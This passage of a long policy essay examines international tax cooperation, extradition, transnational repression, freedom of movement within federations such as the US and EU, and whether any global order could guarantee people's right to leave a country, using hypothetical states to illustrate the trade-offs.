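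Under the Common Reporting Standard, data on a bank account goes to the country where its owner lives. A Dane who stays in Copenhagen can no longer easily hide money in Singapore. If she moves to Dubai, the data goes to the United Arab Emirates, which has no personal income tax, instead of to Denmark. The system makes it harder to move money out while staying at home, but it hardly affects people who emigrate.

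### The minimum tax on companies

In 2021, about 140 countries and territories agreed in principle that large multinational companies should pay at least 15% tax on their profits wherever they earn them. If a German group's subsidiary in a tax haven earns €100 million and pays €5 million in tax, it pays €10 million less than that minimum.

1. The subsidiary's tax rate is 5%, which is 10 points too low.
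2. The rules exempt some profit for companies with real operations in a country. In the first year, this was 8% of the value of their buildings and equipment there plus 10% of their payroll. With 200 million in equipment and a payroll of 40 million, the subsidiary can exempt 20 million.
3. It owes a top-up of 10% on the other 80 million, or 8 million.
4. The haven can collect the 8 million itself. If it doesn't, Germany can collect it from the parent company. If Germany doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can.

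The group pays 13 million either way, so the haven might as well collect the top-up. Countries that adopt the tax can therefore weaken a haven's reason to undercut them, even if the haven does not agree to the tax.

The exemption could matter a great deal in an automated economy. Suppose the subsidiary is a data centre with equipment worth 1.5 billion and no employees. The exemption covers 8% of the equipment's value, or 120 million, which is more than the subsidiary's whole profit, so it owes no top-up. The exemption is due to shrink to 5% by 2033, but the data centre would still owe only 2.5 million. Alstadsæter and colleagues warn that the exemption encourages companies to move production to low-tax countries. They estimated that this and other gaps had cut expected revenue from about 9% of all corporate tax to less than 5%.

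In January 2026, the countries behind the minimum tax weakened it further. For financial years starting in 2026 or later, neither the parent company's country nor the others can charge the top-up to groups based in the United States, according to EY (2026). The country where a subsidiary earns its profit still can. The official reason, according to Mayer Brown (2026), is that American law already taxes these groups enough. The change also followed a proposal in Congress for retaliatory taxes, which Grant Thornton cites as background. Only the United States qualified for this partial exemption when the agreement was announced, according to RSM.

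If the German group were American, it would avoid the 8 million if the haven chose not to collect it, though it might owe some tax under American law. So the haven can again attract American companies by charging them less. The United States used the size of its market to make banks report on American taxpayers, and then to exempt American companies from much of the minimum tax.

### Taxes that follow people who leave

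A country can also keep taxing people after they move. The United States does this to its citizens for life, usually with a credit for taxes they pay abroad. Suppose a woman's home country taxes her dividends at 30% wherever she lives, with a similar credit, and she moves to a country that charges 10%. She pays 10% there and 20% at home, so moving saves her nothing. If the new country charges 40%, she pays 40% there and owes nothing at home.

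An American can stop this only by giving up citizenship, which may trigger an exit tax. The system also burdens people of modest means, including some who were born in the United States but left as babies. Some foreign banks refuse American customers because reporting on them is expensive.

Zucman's narrower proposal is to keep taxing very rich people for some years after they leave a country. If someone made a fortune while living in France for 50 years, France could tax her for another 10 or 15, with a credit for her new country's taxes. He argues that owners respond strongly to taxes partly because governments have made taxes easy to escape. The state whose machines would earn 100 billion a year could pay everyone a basic income of 20,000 only if owners responded weakly, so if Zucman is right, whether it could afford one might depend on cooperation. He would ultimately prefer an international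 agreement. Alstadsæter and colleagues estimate that a 2% annual minimum tax on the wealth of fewer than 3,000 billionaires would raise close to $250 billion.

Unlike an exit tax, a tax that follows an emigrant also covers what she earns after leaving. If she left because officials were stealing public money, she would have to keep paying them for years. The United States taxes its citizens abroad, but they can vote in federal elections. Eritrea charges its citizens abroad 2% of their income and can refuse passports and other documents to those who don't pay. In 2011, the UN Security Council told Eritrea to stop using threats to collect the tax.

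### The United Nations talks

Rich countries wrote most of the existing rules through the OECD. Developing countries want a framework convention on tax at the United Nations, where they have a majority. In a 2024 vote, 125 countries supported the plan, nine opposed it and 46 abstained, according to Internazionale's *Un accordo sulle tasse può cambiare il mondo* (2026). The United States voted against it, and the European countries abstained. The sixth round of talks began in Nairobi on 30 November 2026.

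Negotiators of the UN tax convention still disagree about basic matters. IISD's *Midpoint of the UN Tax Convention Negotiations* (2026) reports that OECD members want the convention to recognise existing systems for exchanging information, but African countries refuse because many countries had no part in designing them. When delegates discussed the article on taxing very rich people on the second day in Nairobi, Malaysia opposed global wealth taxes, and several countries stressed their right to set their own taxes. Sierra Leone complained that the draft only "ensures effective discussion about taxation" and asked for a duty to act instead of a promise to explore options (Tax Justice Network, *UN tax convention*, 2025, a page the campaign group updates during the talks).

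The General Assembly is due to vote on the convention in September 2027 and could adopt it by a simple majority, according to Valori's *Una Cop sulla cooperazione fiscale?*. Each country would then have to ratify it. Without the United States, the convention could still help its members share information, but owners would still have a very large market to move to.

### Extradition and Interpol

A government that wants the emigrant herself usually has to request her extradition, the formal surrender of a suspect for trial. Treaties differ, but most contain similar safeguards. A court checks that the alleged act is a crime in both countries. It can refuse if the offence is political, or if she might face persecution or torture. A minister often makes the final decision, and the requesting country may normally try her only for the crimes named in its request. In *Soering v. United Kingdom* (1989),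 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain could not send a murder suspect to Virginia while he risked years on death row.

Governments can get around the rule on political offences by accusing a critic of an ordinary crime. In 2013, a Russian court convicted the investor Bill Browder in his absence of tax evasion, after he campaigned for sanctions on Russian officials. Interpol, which passes information between the police forces of 196 countries, refused to help find him because it considered the case mainly political.

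Interpol often misses such cases. A government that wants someone arrested abroad can ask it for a red notice, a request for police worldwide to find and provisionally arrest that person. Each country decides whether to act on the notice. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan (2026), in *Collaboration and Resistance*, a report from the American democracy group Freedom House, find that Interpol has 45 people to review more than 10,000 red notices a year, or over 220 each, along with other alerts. Interpol generally presumes that a government's accusations are reasonable. Leaked documents showed that it approved 90% of Russia's requests even after it introduced extra checks in 2022. About half of the requests to remove Russian notices succeeded, although people with strong cases are probably more likely to apply.

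A mistaken Interpol red notice can make travel dangerous for an exile. Croatia detained the Turkmen activist Aya Niyazova over one in 2022, and Polish border guards stopped her over the same notice in September 2025. She reported that Interpol had cancelled it in February 2026.

### Repression across borders

Some governments bypass the courts and turn to transnational repression, the use of violence, threats or other pressure against their critics abroad. Freedom House's *Authoritarian Collaboration Fueled Transnational Repression in 2025*, by Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan, records 126 physical incidents in 2025 and 1,375 since 2014. At least 54 governments have been responsible for such incidents, 30 of them in 2025. China, Vietnam and Russia were responsible for the most that year.

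These counts leave out spyware and threats to relatives at home. The Congressional Research Service's *"Transnational Repression" and U.S. Policy* cites an American intelligence assessment that at least 74 countries bought commercial spyware between 2011 and 2023. Recorded incidents are few compared with the millions living in exile, but one kidnapping can frighten thousands of others into silence.

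Host governments often help other states seize their citizens abroad. In February 2025, Thailand deported 40 Uyghur men to China, although other countries had offered to take them. A Thai deputy minister said the deportation avoided retaliation from China. Kenya helped Uganda seize the opposition politician Kizza Besigye in Nairobi in 2024. It denied this at first, but later admitted it and defended the operation partly by citing its trade with Uganda. Autocrats find it easier to cooperate in this way than to agree on taxes, because a host that hands over a dissident loses little revenue and can expect a favour in return.

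Democracies rarely help foreign security services in this way, but they do deport people into danger. In 2025, the United States sent a Russian dissident and an army deserter back to Russia, where the authorities promptly arrested both.

### Cartel or repair

Brennan and Buchanan compared revenue sharing to a cartel, and would compare the agreements on tax to one too, because a minimum tax resembles an agreement between bakers not to sell below a certain price. Zucman focuses on the people who can't leave. When the rich can avoid taxes by moving themselves or their money, everyone else has to pay more, and he sees agreements to stop this as a remedy.

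The disagreement depends largely on what governments do with the money. If Norland and Westmark agree to charge 40%, each state collects another 10 billion a year. If the governments share it out, every adult receives another 10,000, as Zucman would hope. If officials keep 60% of it, as they did in Carr, each adult receives 4,000 and the officials take 6 billion. Officials who fear neither elections nor revolt could keep all of it. The agreement does not prevent this, and the tests of the Leviathan hypothesis are too weak to show how far competition would have restrained the officials.

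The cartel argument has two weaknesses when applied to an automated economy. First, most residents would own few machines, so competition over taxes would protect them very little. Second, governments with a common tax rate would still compete in other ways. If Norland and Westmark both charge 40%, an owner can still choose the one with better courts. However, governments could return the tax to owners through subsidies, which would undo the agreement.

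The argument against agreements that let governments tax or seize emigrants' wealth abroad is stronger when ordinary people have wealth they can take with them. Suppose a state gives its citizens shares as universal basic capital and then becomes a dictatorship. An emigrant's shares are her best protection, and such an agreement would let the dictatorship take them.

### Taxing fortunes without endangering critics

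In 2011, Lithuania and Poland answered what looked like routine requests from Belarus for information about bank accounts. The accounts belonged to Ales Bialiatski, who used them to fund a human rights group that Belarus refused to register. A Belarusian court sentenced him to four and a half years in prison for tax evasion. Poland's foreign minister apologised, and Bialiatski won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2022.

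Account-reporting treaties normally allow governments to use the data only for tax purposes. That rule would not have helped Bialiatski, because Belarus charged him with a tax crime. To protect people like him, the countries that hold the data would have to consider which government is asking as well as why, and stop sending data to governments that jail their critics. Switzerland suspended its exchange of tax information with Russia in September 2022, but the suspension also protects rich Russians who are hiding money for reasons unrelated to politics.

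Sending data to the country of residence already helps critics who have left, provided they can prove where they live. A tax based on citizenship is riskier for them because it gives their old government a reason to keep track of them. Zucman's version would do less harm if it applied only above a high threshold, such as 100 million, since few dissidents are that rich. Those who are, like Browder, would still need a court in their new country that could refuse to enforce the old government's tax claim.

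Governments could also let a state that is owed tax ask a foreign court for the debtor's assets, but not have her arrested or cancel her passport over the debt. Some people who had hidden their money well would then live comfortably abroad without paying. Extradition for serious fraud might still be justified if a court first examined the evidence and the motive for the request. Interpol already has a policy of cancelling red notices against recognised refugees when the country they fled requested them.

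The UN talks may produce principles of this kind. The draft terms of reference said tax cooperation should respect states' human rights obligations, according to Dawn. Lyla Latif, a Kenyan tax lawyer, hopes the convention will also protect taxpayers' rights (taz's *Juristin über UN-Steuerverhandlungen*). But host governments would have to apply these principles even when they would gain by ignoring them. A dissident who can't earn a wage and has no savings brings her host no revenue, while her old government may offer investment or trade in exchange for her. Her safety depends on whether the host's courts can stop the government from handing her over and whether voters would punish it for doing so.

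## Guaranteed movement inside federations

A person can move from Ohio to Oregon without an exit permit from Ohio or a visa from Oregon. Federations and the European Union are the main working examples of guaranteed exit, because their members must let people leave and admit those who arrive. For the guarantee to be complete, each member must also let people keep their property when they leave, treat newcomers the same as existing residents, and obey a court it does not control.

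Equal treatment matters most to people who have neither a wage nor savings. In the United States, poor people won the right to enter another state nearly three decades before they won the right to equal support there.

### The American cases

In December 1939, Fred Edwards drove from California to Texas to fetch his wife's unemployed brother, Frank Duncan. Duncan set out with about $20 and had none left when they reached California. California law made it a crime to knowingly bring a poor nonresident there, and Edwards got a suspended six-month jail sentence.

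The U.S. Supreme Court overturned Edwards's conviction in *Edwards v. California* (1941). California complained that migrants were costing it staggering sums, but the Court held that no state may shut its borders to escape a problem that all the states share. It also pointed out that the people the law kept out could not put political pressure on California's legislature. Because they had no voice in the state, only a federal rule could protect them.

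The ruling did not decide whether California had to support Duncan once he was there. By the 1960s, 41 states made newly arrived families wait a year for the main welfare benefit for children, according to the reference article *Shapiro v. Thompson (1969)* (2006). Vivian Thompson, a pregnant 19-year-old with a son, moved from Massachusetts to Connecticut in 1966 to live with her mother, who soon ran out of money to support them. Connecticut refused Thompson welfare because she had arrived too recently, although it would have waived the wait if she had come with a genuine job offer.

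In *Shapiro v. Thompson* (1969), the Court struck down this rule and similar ones in Pennsylvania and Washington, D.C. It reasoned that a poor person will hesitate to move if she cannot fall back on welfare in her first year, when she may need it most. States may not try to keep poor people out, even those who come for higher benefits. The states argued that long-term residents deserved more because they had paid more tax. The Court replied that this reasoning would let a state ration schools, parks and police protection by past tax payments. An American state therefore cannot reserve its services for residents with a high net contribution.

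California tried a milder rule in 1992. For their first year, newcomers would get only what their previous state paid. A mother with one child normally received $456 a month, but one from Arizona would have received $275. The Court rejected this too, in *Saenz v. Roe* (1999). It held that the right to travel includes a new resident's right to equal treatment, so the rule was unlawful whether or not it deterred anyone from moving. The Court said that states do not "have any right to select their citizens". Congress had authorised such rules in 1996, but the Court held that it could not waive a constitutional right.

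An engineer with a salary can ignore a one-year wait for benefits, but a woman who lives on a basic income of 20,000 a year would need 20,000 in savings to get through it, so the right to enter would be of little use to her.

Alaska tested the guarantee with a plan to share its oil wealth according to length of residence. Oil supplied 89% of the state's revenue in 1981, or more than $13,000 per adult. The plan would have paid every adult $50 for each year of residence since 1959, so a recent arrival would get $50 and someone who had lived there since 1959 would get $1,050. The US Supreme Court struck it down in *Zobel v. Williams* (1982) because rewarding people for past contributions was not a legitimate purpose. By the same reasoning, a state funded by automated production could not pay some residents more just because they had lived there longer.

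Alaska now pays everyone the same dividend, but only after a full calendar year of residence. The Court might also accept a wait for universal basic capital. In *Saenz*, it distinguished welfare, which people would spend in California, from a "readily portable benefit" such as a divorce or a college education. Shares are portable, so a newcomer could collect them and leave.

### The European means test

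EU citizens can enter any member country with an identity card and stay for three months. After that, they have a right to remain if they work, study or have health insurance and enough money to support themselves. Jobseekers can stay longer while they have a genuine chance of finding work. After five years of lawful residence, people can stay permanently without meeting these conditions.

In *Dano v Jobcenter Leipzig* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union allowed Germany to refuse Elisabeta Dano, a Romanian living in Leipzig, a subsistence benefit that it would have paid to a German in her position. Dano had never had a job in either country, and nothing suggested that she was looking for one. The court held that only people who meet the conditions for residence can demand equal treatment, and that a government may ignore the benefit someone is claiming when it checks whether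 she has enough to live on. Otherwise, the benefit itself would give every claimant enough money to meet the residence conditions.

Düsterhaus's *Timeo Danones et dona petentes* describes residence under this ruling as a privilege of people who can support themselves. The case was about benefits, not deportation, and EU law forbids governments to expel people automatically for claiming benefits. But Dano had a sister to live with, and someone without relatives would probably have had to go home.

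People who lose their jobs have more protection, because they keep the rights of a worker if they had been employed for more than a year and register as jobseekers. In March 2026, the court ruled that this employment must be one continuous period, according to NEFIS (2026), a newsletter for judges. Someone who lost a long-held job to a machine could therefore stay, but a person who moved after automation and never found work could not rely on this rule.

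If machines did all the work, nobody could qualify for residence by having a job. A woman whose basic income stopped when she left home would have no money to show her new country, and she could not count the basic income it paid its own residents. With 20,000 a year in dividends from basic capital, she would probably qualify, because a member state may not demand more than the income below which its own citizens can claim social assistance. The European rules would therefore let people who own capital move, but keep most others at home. Her old country could remedy this by continuing to pay her basic income for five years, until she gained permanent residence. EU law already lets pensioners take their state pensions to another member state, but not subsistence benefits like the one Dano wanted.

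The court has done more to protect property. In 2004, it ruled that France could not tax a man's unrealised gains just because he was moving to Belgium, since people who stayed were taxed only when they sold. In a Dutch case two years later, it objected to a demand for security and said the tax had to take account of losses after the move. It has since allowed governments to charge interest and collect the tax in instalments, but a founder can still move with her shares from one member state to another and pay the exit tax later.

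### Moving without services in China

China is not a federation, but it shows the limits of free movement without equal treatment. Every citizen has a household registration, or hukou, in a particular place, usually inherited from a parent. For decades the system restricted movement itself. Police could detain migrants who lacked the right papers and send them home until 2003, when a young man's death in custody in Guangzhou led the government to abolish the practice.

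People can now travel and work almost anywhere in China, but many of their rights to schooling, health insurance and housing depend on where they are registered. A cook from rural Sichuan can work in Beijing for 20 years, but her daughter may have to go back to Sichuan to take the university entrance exam. At the end of 2023, about 66% of China's people lived in towns and cities but only about 48% had an urban registration, a difference of roughly 250 million people.

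Reforms have made it much easier to register in smaller cities. In 2014 the government announced an end to the formal distinction between rural and urban registration, and in 2016 it introduced a national system of residence permits that gives migrants some local services. In a five-year plan issued in July 2024, it told cities with fewer than 3 million urban residents to drop their remaining restrictions and those with 3 to 5 million to relax theirs. The largest cities can still choose whom to register. Beijing gives points for education, steady employment and social insurance payments, and registers only about 6,000 people a year this way. Someone who had never had a job could not earn most of those points.

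### Whether benefits attract people

Governments defend waiting periods and means tests by saying that generous benefits attract poor people. The best evidence for this is from Denmark. *The Welfare Magnet Hypothesis* (2020), by Ole Agersnap, Amalie Jensen and Henrik Kleven, examines a Danish rule much like California's. In 2002, Denmark cut benefits for new immigrants from outside the EU by about half. Danes and EU immigrants kept theirs, so they served as comparison groups. Net immigration by the affected group fell by about 5,000 people a year, and it recovered after Denmark repealed the cut in 2012. The estimated elasticity was 1.3, so a 10% cut in benefits reduces migration by about 13%.

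In *Saenz*, by contrast, California did not dispute evidence that benefits had little effect on where poor people lived. Its benefits were the sixth highest in the country but ranked only 18th after allowing for housing costs. An undisputed claim in a lawsuit is weaker evidence than a careful study. But both findings may be right, since many of the immigrants in the Danish study were leaving home anyway and had to pick a country, whereas a poor family in Arizona could stay where it was.

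Members may cut benefits even if few people move, because they fear that more will. Matz Dahlberg and Karin Edmark estimated in 2008 that a Swedish municipality cut its welfare benefits by about 40 kronor when its neighbours cut theirs by 100. David Figlio and colleagues found in 1999 that American states reacted more strongly to their neighbours' cuts than to their increases. The typical state's main family benefit lost nearly half its value after inflation between 1970 and the mid-1990s. *Shapiro* may have contributed to this decline, but legislatures also let inflation erode benefits while federal food aid grew.

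Automation could make the differences between members much larger. Suppose Norland collects 30 billion a year from its machines and Westmark collects 10 billion. Each has a million adults and shares the money equally among them, so Norland pays each adult 30,000 and Westmark pays 10,000. If people cared only about money and Norland had to treat newcomers equally, half a million would move there from Westmark, and both payments would become 20,000. Norland's original residents would each lose 10,000 a year, and many of them would want to close the border.

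Norland could instead give Westmark 10 billion a year. Both would then pay each resident 20,000, and nobody would have to move for the money. But family and language keep most people at home. If only 50,000 moved, Norland's payment would fall only to about 28,600, so its voters might prefer open borders to sharing the revenue.

### Canada's grants

Many federations do share revenue, and some of their formulas make a resident worth having even if she pays no tax. Canada's equalisation programme gives money to provinces that could raise less than the average per head. In simplified form, a province receives

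*N* × *t* × (*b* − *B*/*N*)

where *N* is its population, *t* is the average provincial tax rate, *b* is the average amount of taxable income and property per head across the provinces, and *B* is the total amount in this province. This is the same as

*t* × (*N* × *b* − *B*)

Suppose the average tax rate raises an average of 10,000 per head, and a province charges that rate.

| What happens | Change in the province's own taxes | Change in its grant | Overall effect |
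|---|---|---|---|
| A person who pays no tax arrives | 0 | +10,000 | +10,000 |
| A person who pays 30,000 arrives | +30,000 | −20,000 | +10,000 |
| A data centre that pays 5 million leaves | −5 million | +5 million | 0 |

If the province is too small to affect the average, every resident adds 10,000 to its revenue, however much tax she pays. The owner of the data centre can no longer put pressure on the province by threatening to leave. This is the opposite of Carr, where officials had to please the owner but could ignore the households. The province also has less reason to attract or look after businesses, which is a common criticism of equalisation.

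The real programme is less generous. It assesses several kinds of tax separately, usually counts only half of the revenue from natural resources, and limits how fast total payments can grow. Provinces that can raise more revenue than average, such as Alberta, receive nothing from it, so a penniless newcomer brings them no equalisation money. Every province does receive federal money for health and social programmes, roughly C$1,700 for each resident in 2025–26.

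Canada's formula also leaves out differences in the cost of serving residents, while Australia's allows for the higher cost of some groups, such as people in remote areas. Canada's constitution has committed the federal government to the principle of equalisation since 1982 but does not set an amount. China has used a related incentive since 2016, linking some central grants and building-land quotas to the number of migrants a city registers.

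### What makes members keep the rules

A right to move needs someone to enforce it. In early 1936, the Los Angeles police chief sent more than 100 officers to California's borders to turn back people without money, and the officers stayed for weeks. The Supreme Court has no police to stop such a blockade, but the president can send troops to enforce federal court orders, as Dwight Eisenhower did in Arkansas in 1957 when the governor resisted school desegregation.

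The EU has no army, yet its members mostly obey its court. National judges apply EU law themselves, and a government that defies a ruling can lose money. Since June 2024, Hungary has owed a fine of €1 million a day for breaking EU asylum rules, and the European Commission has deducted the fines from its EU funding. This enforcement works only on members that want to stay. Britain left the EU in 2020, and when free movement ended that December, its citizens lost the right to settle in 27 countries, although those already living there could generally remain. An American state cannot lawfully leave on its own decision, and the federal government fought a civil war to stop states from doing so.

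A few cases suggest, but do not prove, that a federation's members are more willing to admit poor people when common taxes help pay for relief. England's settlement law of 1662 let parishes remove newcomers who might need support, and the American colonies copied it. Each locality paid for its own poor, so it had a reason to send them elsewhere. By the time of *Edwards*, the federal government paid for much of the relief, including the aid Duncan received in California, and the Court cited this when it called poverty a national concern. The EU's budget is only about 1% of its members' income, and its members still insist on a means test.

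A sense of common citizenship helps explain why voters tolerate these costs. In *Edwards*, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that national citizenship "means nothing" unless it includes the right to enter any state. Many Californians resented migrants like Duncan, but they could hardly deny that these migrants were Americans.

The world has little of what makes the guarantee work inside federations. No higher authority can force the strongest states to comply. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction, and a person whom a country turns away cannot bring a case before it. Most people feel much less obligation to foreigners than to fellow citizens. There is also no common tax, and rich countries together give well under 1% of their income in aid to poorer ones. A country that admitted someone with no income would therefore bear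 almost the whole cost of supporting them.

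## Whether a global order could guarantee exit

Most governments have promised to let people leave, although no world authority can enforce that promise. Article 13 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own, and to return to their country. The declaration is not a treaty, but the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) made the right to leave binding on states that ratify it.

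### What the law allows

Under Article 12 of the covenant, a government may restrict the right to leave only by law, and only where necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or other people's rights. The restriction must also be consistent with the rest of the covenant. Unlike the ban on torture, which can never be suspended, the right to leave can be suspended in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the situation strictly requires.

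These exceptions are narrower than they look, according to the UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 27* (1999), a guide to Article 12 from the experts who monitor the covenant. Officials have to follow precise criteria, give reasons and use the least intrusive measure that would work. They may not stop someone from leaving merely because she knows state secrets, which was the usual Soviet excuse for keeping refuseniks in the country. The committee also criticises governments that demand an employer's reference, an invitation from abroad or an excessive passport fee, and considers it a violation to require a man's consent before a woman can leave.

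Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a citizen is entitled to a passport even if she already lives abroad. Uruguay's military government refused one to Sophie Vidal Martins, a journalist living in Mexico, and offered her only a document for returning home. She declined it for her own safety, and in 1982 the UN Human Rights Committee found that Uruguay had violated her right to leave. But the committee can't issue a passport or force a government to do so. A person can complain to it only if the state concerned has accepted a separate protocol, and China has signed the covenant but not ratified it.

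### No duty to admit

The right to leave a country is a claim against that country's government. The UN Human Rights Committee accepts that people may choose their destination, but in discussing foreigners whom a state expels, it adds that the chosen country has to agree. Article 14 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights lets people seek asylum from persecution but does not oblige any government to grant it. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids governments to arbitrarily bar people from their own country, so the only country that has to admit an emigrant is usually the one she is trying to leave.

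In May 1939, the liner *St. Louis* left Hamburg with 937 passengers, nearly all of them Jewish refugees whom Germany was glad to let go. Cuba allowed 28 ashore, and the United States and Canada took none. The ship returned to Europe, where Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands took in the remaining passengers. Of these, 254 later died in the Holocaust.

Today someone without a visa may not be able to board a flight. Many countries fine airlines for bringing in passengers without the right papers, so check-in staff turn them away before they reach their own country's border guards. The committee asks governments to report such fines if they affect people's right to leave another country.

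The philosopher David Miller argued in 2005 that the right to leave a country doesn't oblige any particular country to admit the person leaving, just as the right to marry doesn't oblige anyone in particular to accept a proposal. The comparison is limited because a person can live unmarried if everyone turns her down, but she has to stay under the government she wanted to escape if no other country admits her.

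### Designs for a world of many communities

Several writers have imagined a world in which people can always move to a community that suits them better. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) describes a thought experiment in which anyone can create a world by imagining it, and anyone who dislikes a world can leave and imagine another. A world lasts only if nobody in it would rather be elsewhere. Nozick argued that worlds competing for members would offer each person roughly what she adds to the others' lives, much as firms competing for a worker pay her what she adds to their output.

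In his practical version, people form whatever communities they like, while a central authority stops communities from invading one another and protects the right to leave. No community has to admit anyone, so if communities offer each person only what that person contributes, a woman who costs 5,000 a year and contributes nothing will get no offers.

Chandran Kukathas gives the guarantor a smaller role in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). He compares a free society to a group of islands, where associations tolerate one another even if some treat their own members harshly. Nobody may stop a member from leaving, but nobody has to help her. He considers her free to leave even if she would lose almost everything by doing so. The state mainly keeps the peace. Kukathas had written in 1992 that a real freedom to leave depends on a wider society that is open to people who leave their groups. Between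 countries, this would require open immigration.

The blogger Scott Alexander gave the idea a stronger enforcer in his 2014 essay on the "Archipelago". In it, a wizard supplies a large number of empty islands, and groups settle them under whatever rules they choose. A common government, UniGov, prevents wars, deals with problems that spread between islands, such as pollution, and makes sure people can leave. It also has to look after the interests of children, who did not choose their island. The wizard's islands give people somewhere to go, but the real world has almost no unclaimed land.

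People who think about life after advanced AI have revived interest in these designs. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a family of "liberal pluralist" futures in which the right to leave stops anyone from imposing their idea of a good society on others. These futures need enough space and resources for people to have somewhere to go. They also need courts, treaties or constitutions that can restrain even actors with far more capable AI than everyone else. According to the survey, supporters of these futures have not worked out what these institutions would be.

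In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, Ramsahoye (2026) calls for a democratic world federation that guarantees freedom of entry as well as exit. If a regime locked its people in, the federation might have to dismantle it, though by non-violent means.

| Design | Who protects the right to leave | Who has to admit people | What people live on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick | A central authority | Nobody | Whatever a community offers them |
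| Kukathas | A state that keeps the peace | Nobody, but the wider society must be open | Their own means |
| Alexander | UniGov | Nobody, because land is plentiful | What their island produces |
| Liberal-pluralist futures | Left open | Left open | Wealth produced by AI |
| Ramsahoye | A world federation | Every community, in principle | Left open |

### An enforcer nobody can leave

A body able to guarantee exit might itself be a government that nobody could leave. The argument runs as follows:

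1. To guarantee exit everywhere, someone must make every government release people who want to go, find them a place to live and protect their property.
2. Only a body stronger than any government can do this.
3. If its authority covers the whole world, nobody can leave it.
4. Rulers whom nobody can leave are more likely to become tyrants, and to remain in power if they do.

The first step overstates how much force is necessary. The state that taxes machines saves 22,000 a year when a harmless resident leaves, so in an automated economy nobody would have to force it to let most people go. Force would be needed mainly for people the state still wants to keep, such as critics and engineers who know secrets. Property is easier to protect if people hold it in many countries.

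Emigrants need only one willing country with enough room, and money can make a country willing. Suppose a fund pays each emigrant 20,000 a year and, as in the earlier examples, she costs her new country 2,000 a year more than she pays it in tax. If the fund also pays the country 4,000 a year, the country gains 2,000 a year by admitting her. The fund then spends 24,000 a year per person, or 1.2 trillion for 50 million people. That is 1.2% of output in a world that produces 100 trillion a year, which is affordable but at least 300 times the UN's regular budget. A body that could collect that much from the owners of machines would be powerful even without an army, so the second step is partly right after all.

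The third step is true almost by definition, and the survey of post-AGI futures calls such a body a "non-exitable enforcement layer". Whether this is dangerous depends on the fourth step.

Caplan's "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophic risks, argues that a totalitarian world government could last longer than past totalitarian regimes, which have been short-lived. Nazi Germany lost a war, while the Soviet and Chinese regimes became much milder after Stalin and Mao died. To last, a regime has to find new leaders who believe in it. Extracts that Caplan posted on Econlib (2005) explain why this is hard while freer countries exist. If future leaders see the outside world, they may lose faith in the system, but if the regime isolates them, the country falls behind its rivals. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals, so it could isolate everyone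 without falling behind.

In a passage he quoted on Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5% chance that such a government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand, though he admitted that this involved guesswork. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the risk much lower because most long-lasting totalitarian regimes would not be truly perpetual. However, Caplan's estimate does not require the regime to last forever. The article also argues that some increase in global cooperation is probably worth the risk, because it would help to prevent other catastrophes.

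The legal scholar Ilya Somin, writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries about a democratic world government too. Its voters could still choose badly, and people harmed by its policies would have nowhere to go. He also supposes it has a 1% chance each year of becoming a dictatorship, which would make the chance over a century about 63%.

Caplan and Somin are both writing about a world government that can tax, police and legislate. A guarantor of exit would not need most of these powers. If it only issued travel documents and paid host countries, nobody would have to flee it, so their argument would apply only if it gained further powers.

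### Ways to restrain the guarantor

The simplest safeguard is to write narrow powers into the guarantor's charter. It could hear complaints, issue documents and make payments, but would have no authority over people who stayed. Somin doubts that such limits would last, since the central governments of the United States, Canada and Australia all gained power over time, especially during crises. *Mapping Positive Visions* suggests making the rules hard but not impossible to change, like a constitution. However, narrower powers would also leave the guarantor less able to help someone whom a strong state is determined to hold.

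Several guarantors would be safer than one. Suppose two leagues of states each guarantee movement among their own members, and each league has the 1% yearly risk of becoming a dictatorship that Somin imagines. If the risks are independent and neither league recovers once it falls, the chance that both are dictatorships after a century is about 40%. With three leagues, the chance that all are dictatorships is about 25%. The real risks would probably be linked, because the same technology or crisis could affect every league. Still, as long as one league stays free, those that have fallen face the kind of rival that Caplan thinks totalitarian regimes find hard to survive.

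Under this arrangement, however, nobody can enforce exit from one league to another. A league that turned into a dictatorship could wall its people in, as East Germany did. Only a single order could guarantee exit completely, but protection against that order requires somewhere outside it, so no design can fully provide both. An incomplete guarantee seems the smaller danger, because people can repair it later.

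Members might also enforce the rules on one another without a central enforcer. The political scientist Barry Weingast modeled a similar problem in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997). In his model, a ruler can mistreat one group of citizens as long as another group keeps supporting him. The groups can stop him by resisting together, but each will resist only if it expects the other to, and they may disagree about what counts as mistreatment. A constitution helps by setting clear limits on the ruler, so that both groups know when to resist.

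Suppose Norland gains 10 billion a year by confiscating emigrants' property. Nine other states can each cut off trade with Norland, and each one that does so costs Norland 2 billion and loses 0.5 billion itself. A state that acts alone bears this loss and achieves nothing. If six act together, Norland loses 12 billion, which is more than it gains, so it has a reason to stop. A treaty that defines confiscation precisely makes each state more confident that the others will act, although each would still prefer that the others bear the cost.

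In Weingast's model, citizens resist partly because the ruler may turn on them next. Governments would have less reason to defend other countries' residents, who may bring them no revenue. Some might even want to confiscate emigrants' property themselves. Joint action by governments therefore looks more promising for rich investors, whom many governments want to attract, than for someone with nothing.

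A clear rule can still help a government looking for a reason to let people go. In September 1989, Hungary suspended a 1969 agreement under which it had stopped East Germans from crossing to the West. It cited the Refugee Convention, which it had joined that spring. Hungary also wanted good relations with West Germany, so the convention was probably more a justification than a motive.

### Who can use a right to leave

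Even a perfectly enforced right to leave may be of little use to the people who need it most. The political theorist Susan Moller Okin made this objection in a 2002 essay on women in minority groups. In some strict religious or traditional communities, girls get less schooling than boys, marry young and grow up believing that they should obey. By the time a woman is legally free to leave, she may have children, no money and little idea of how people live elsewhere. Okin was writing about groups inside liberal states, where the police and a welfare office are usually nearby, so a woman in a closed country would find leaving even harder.

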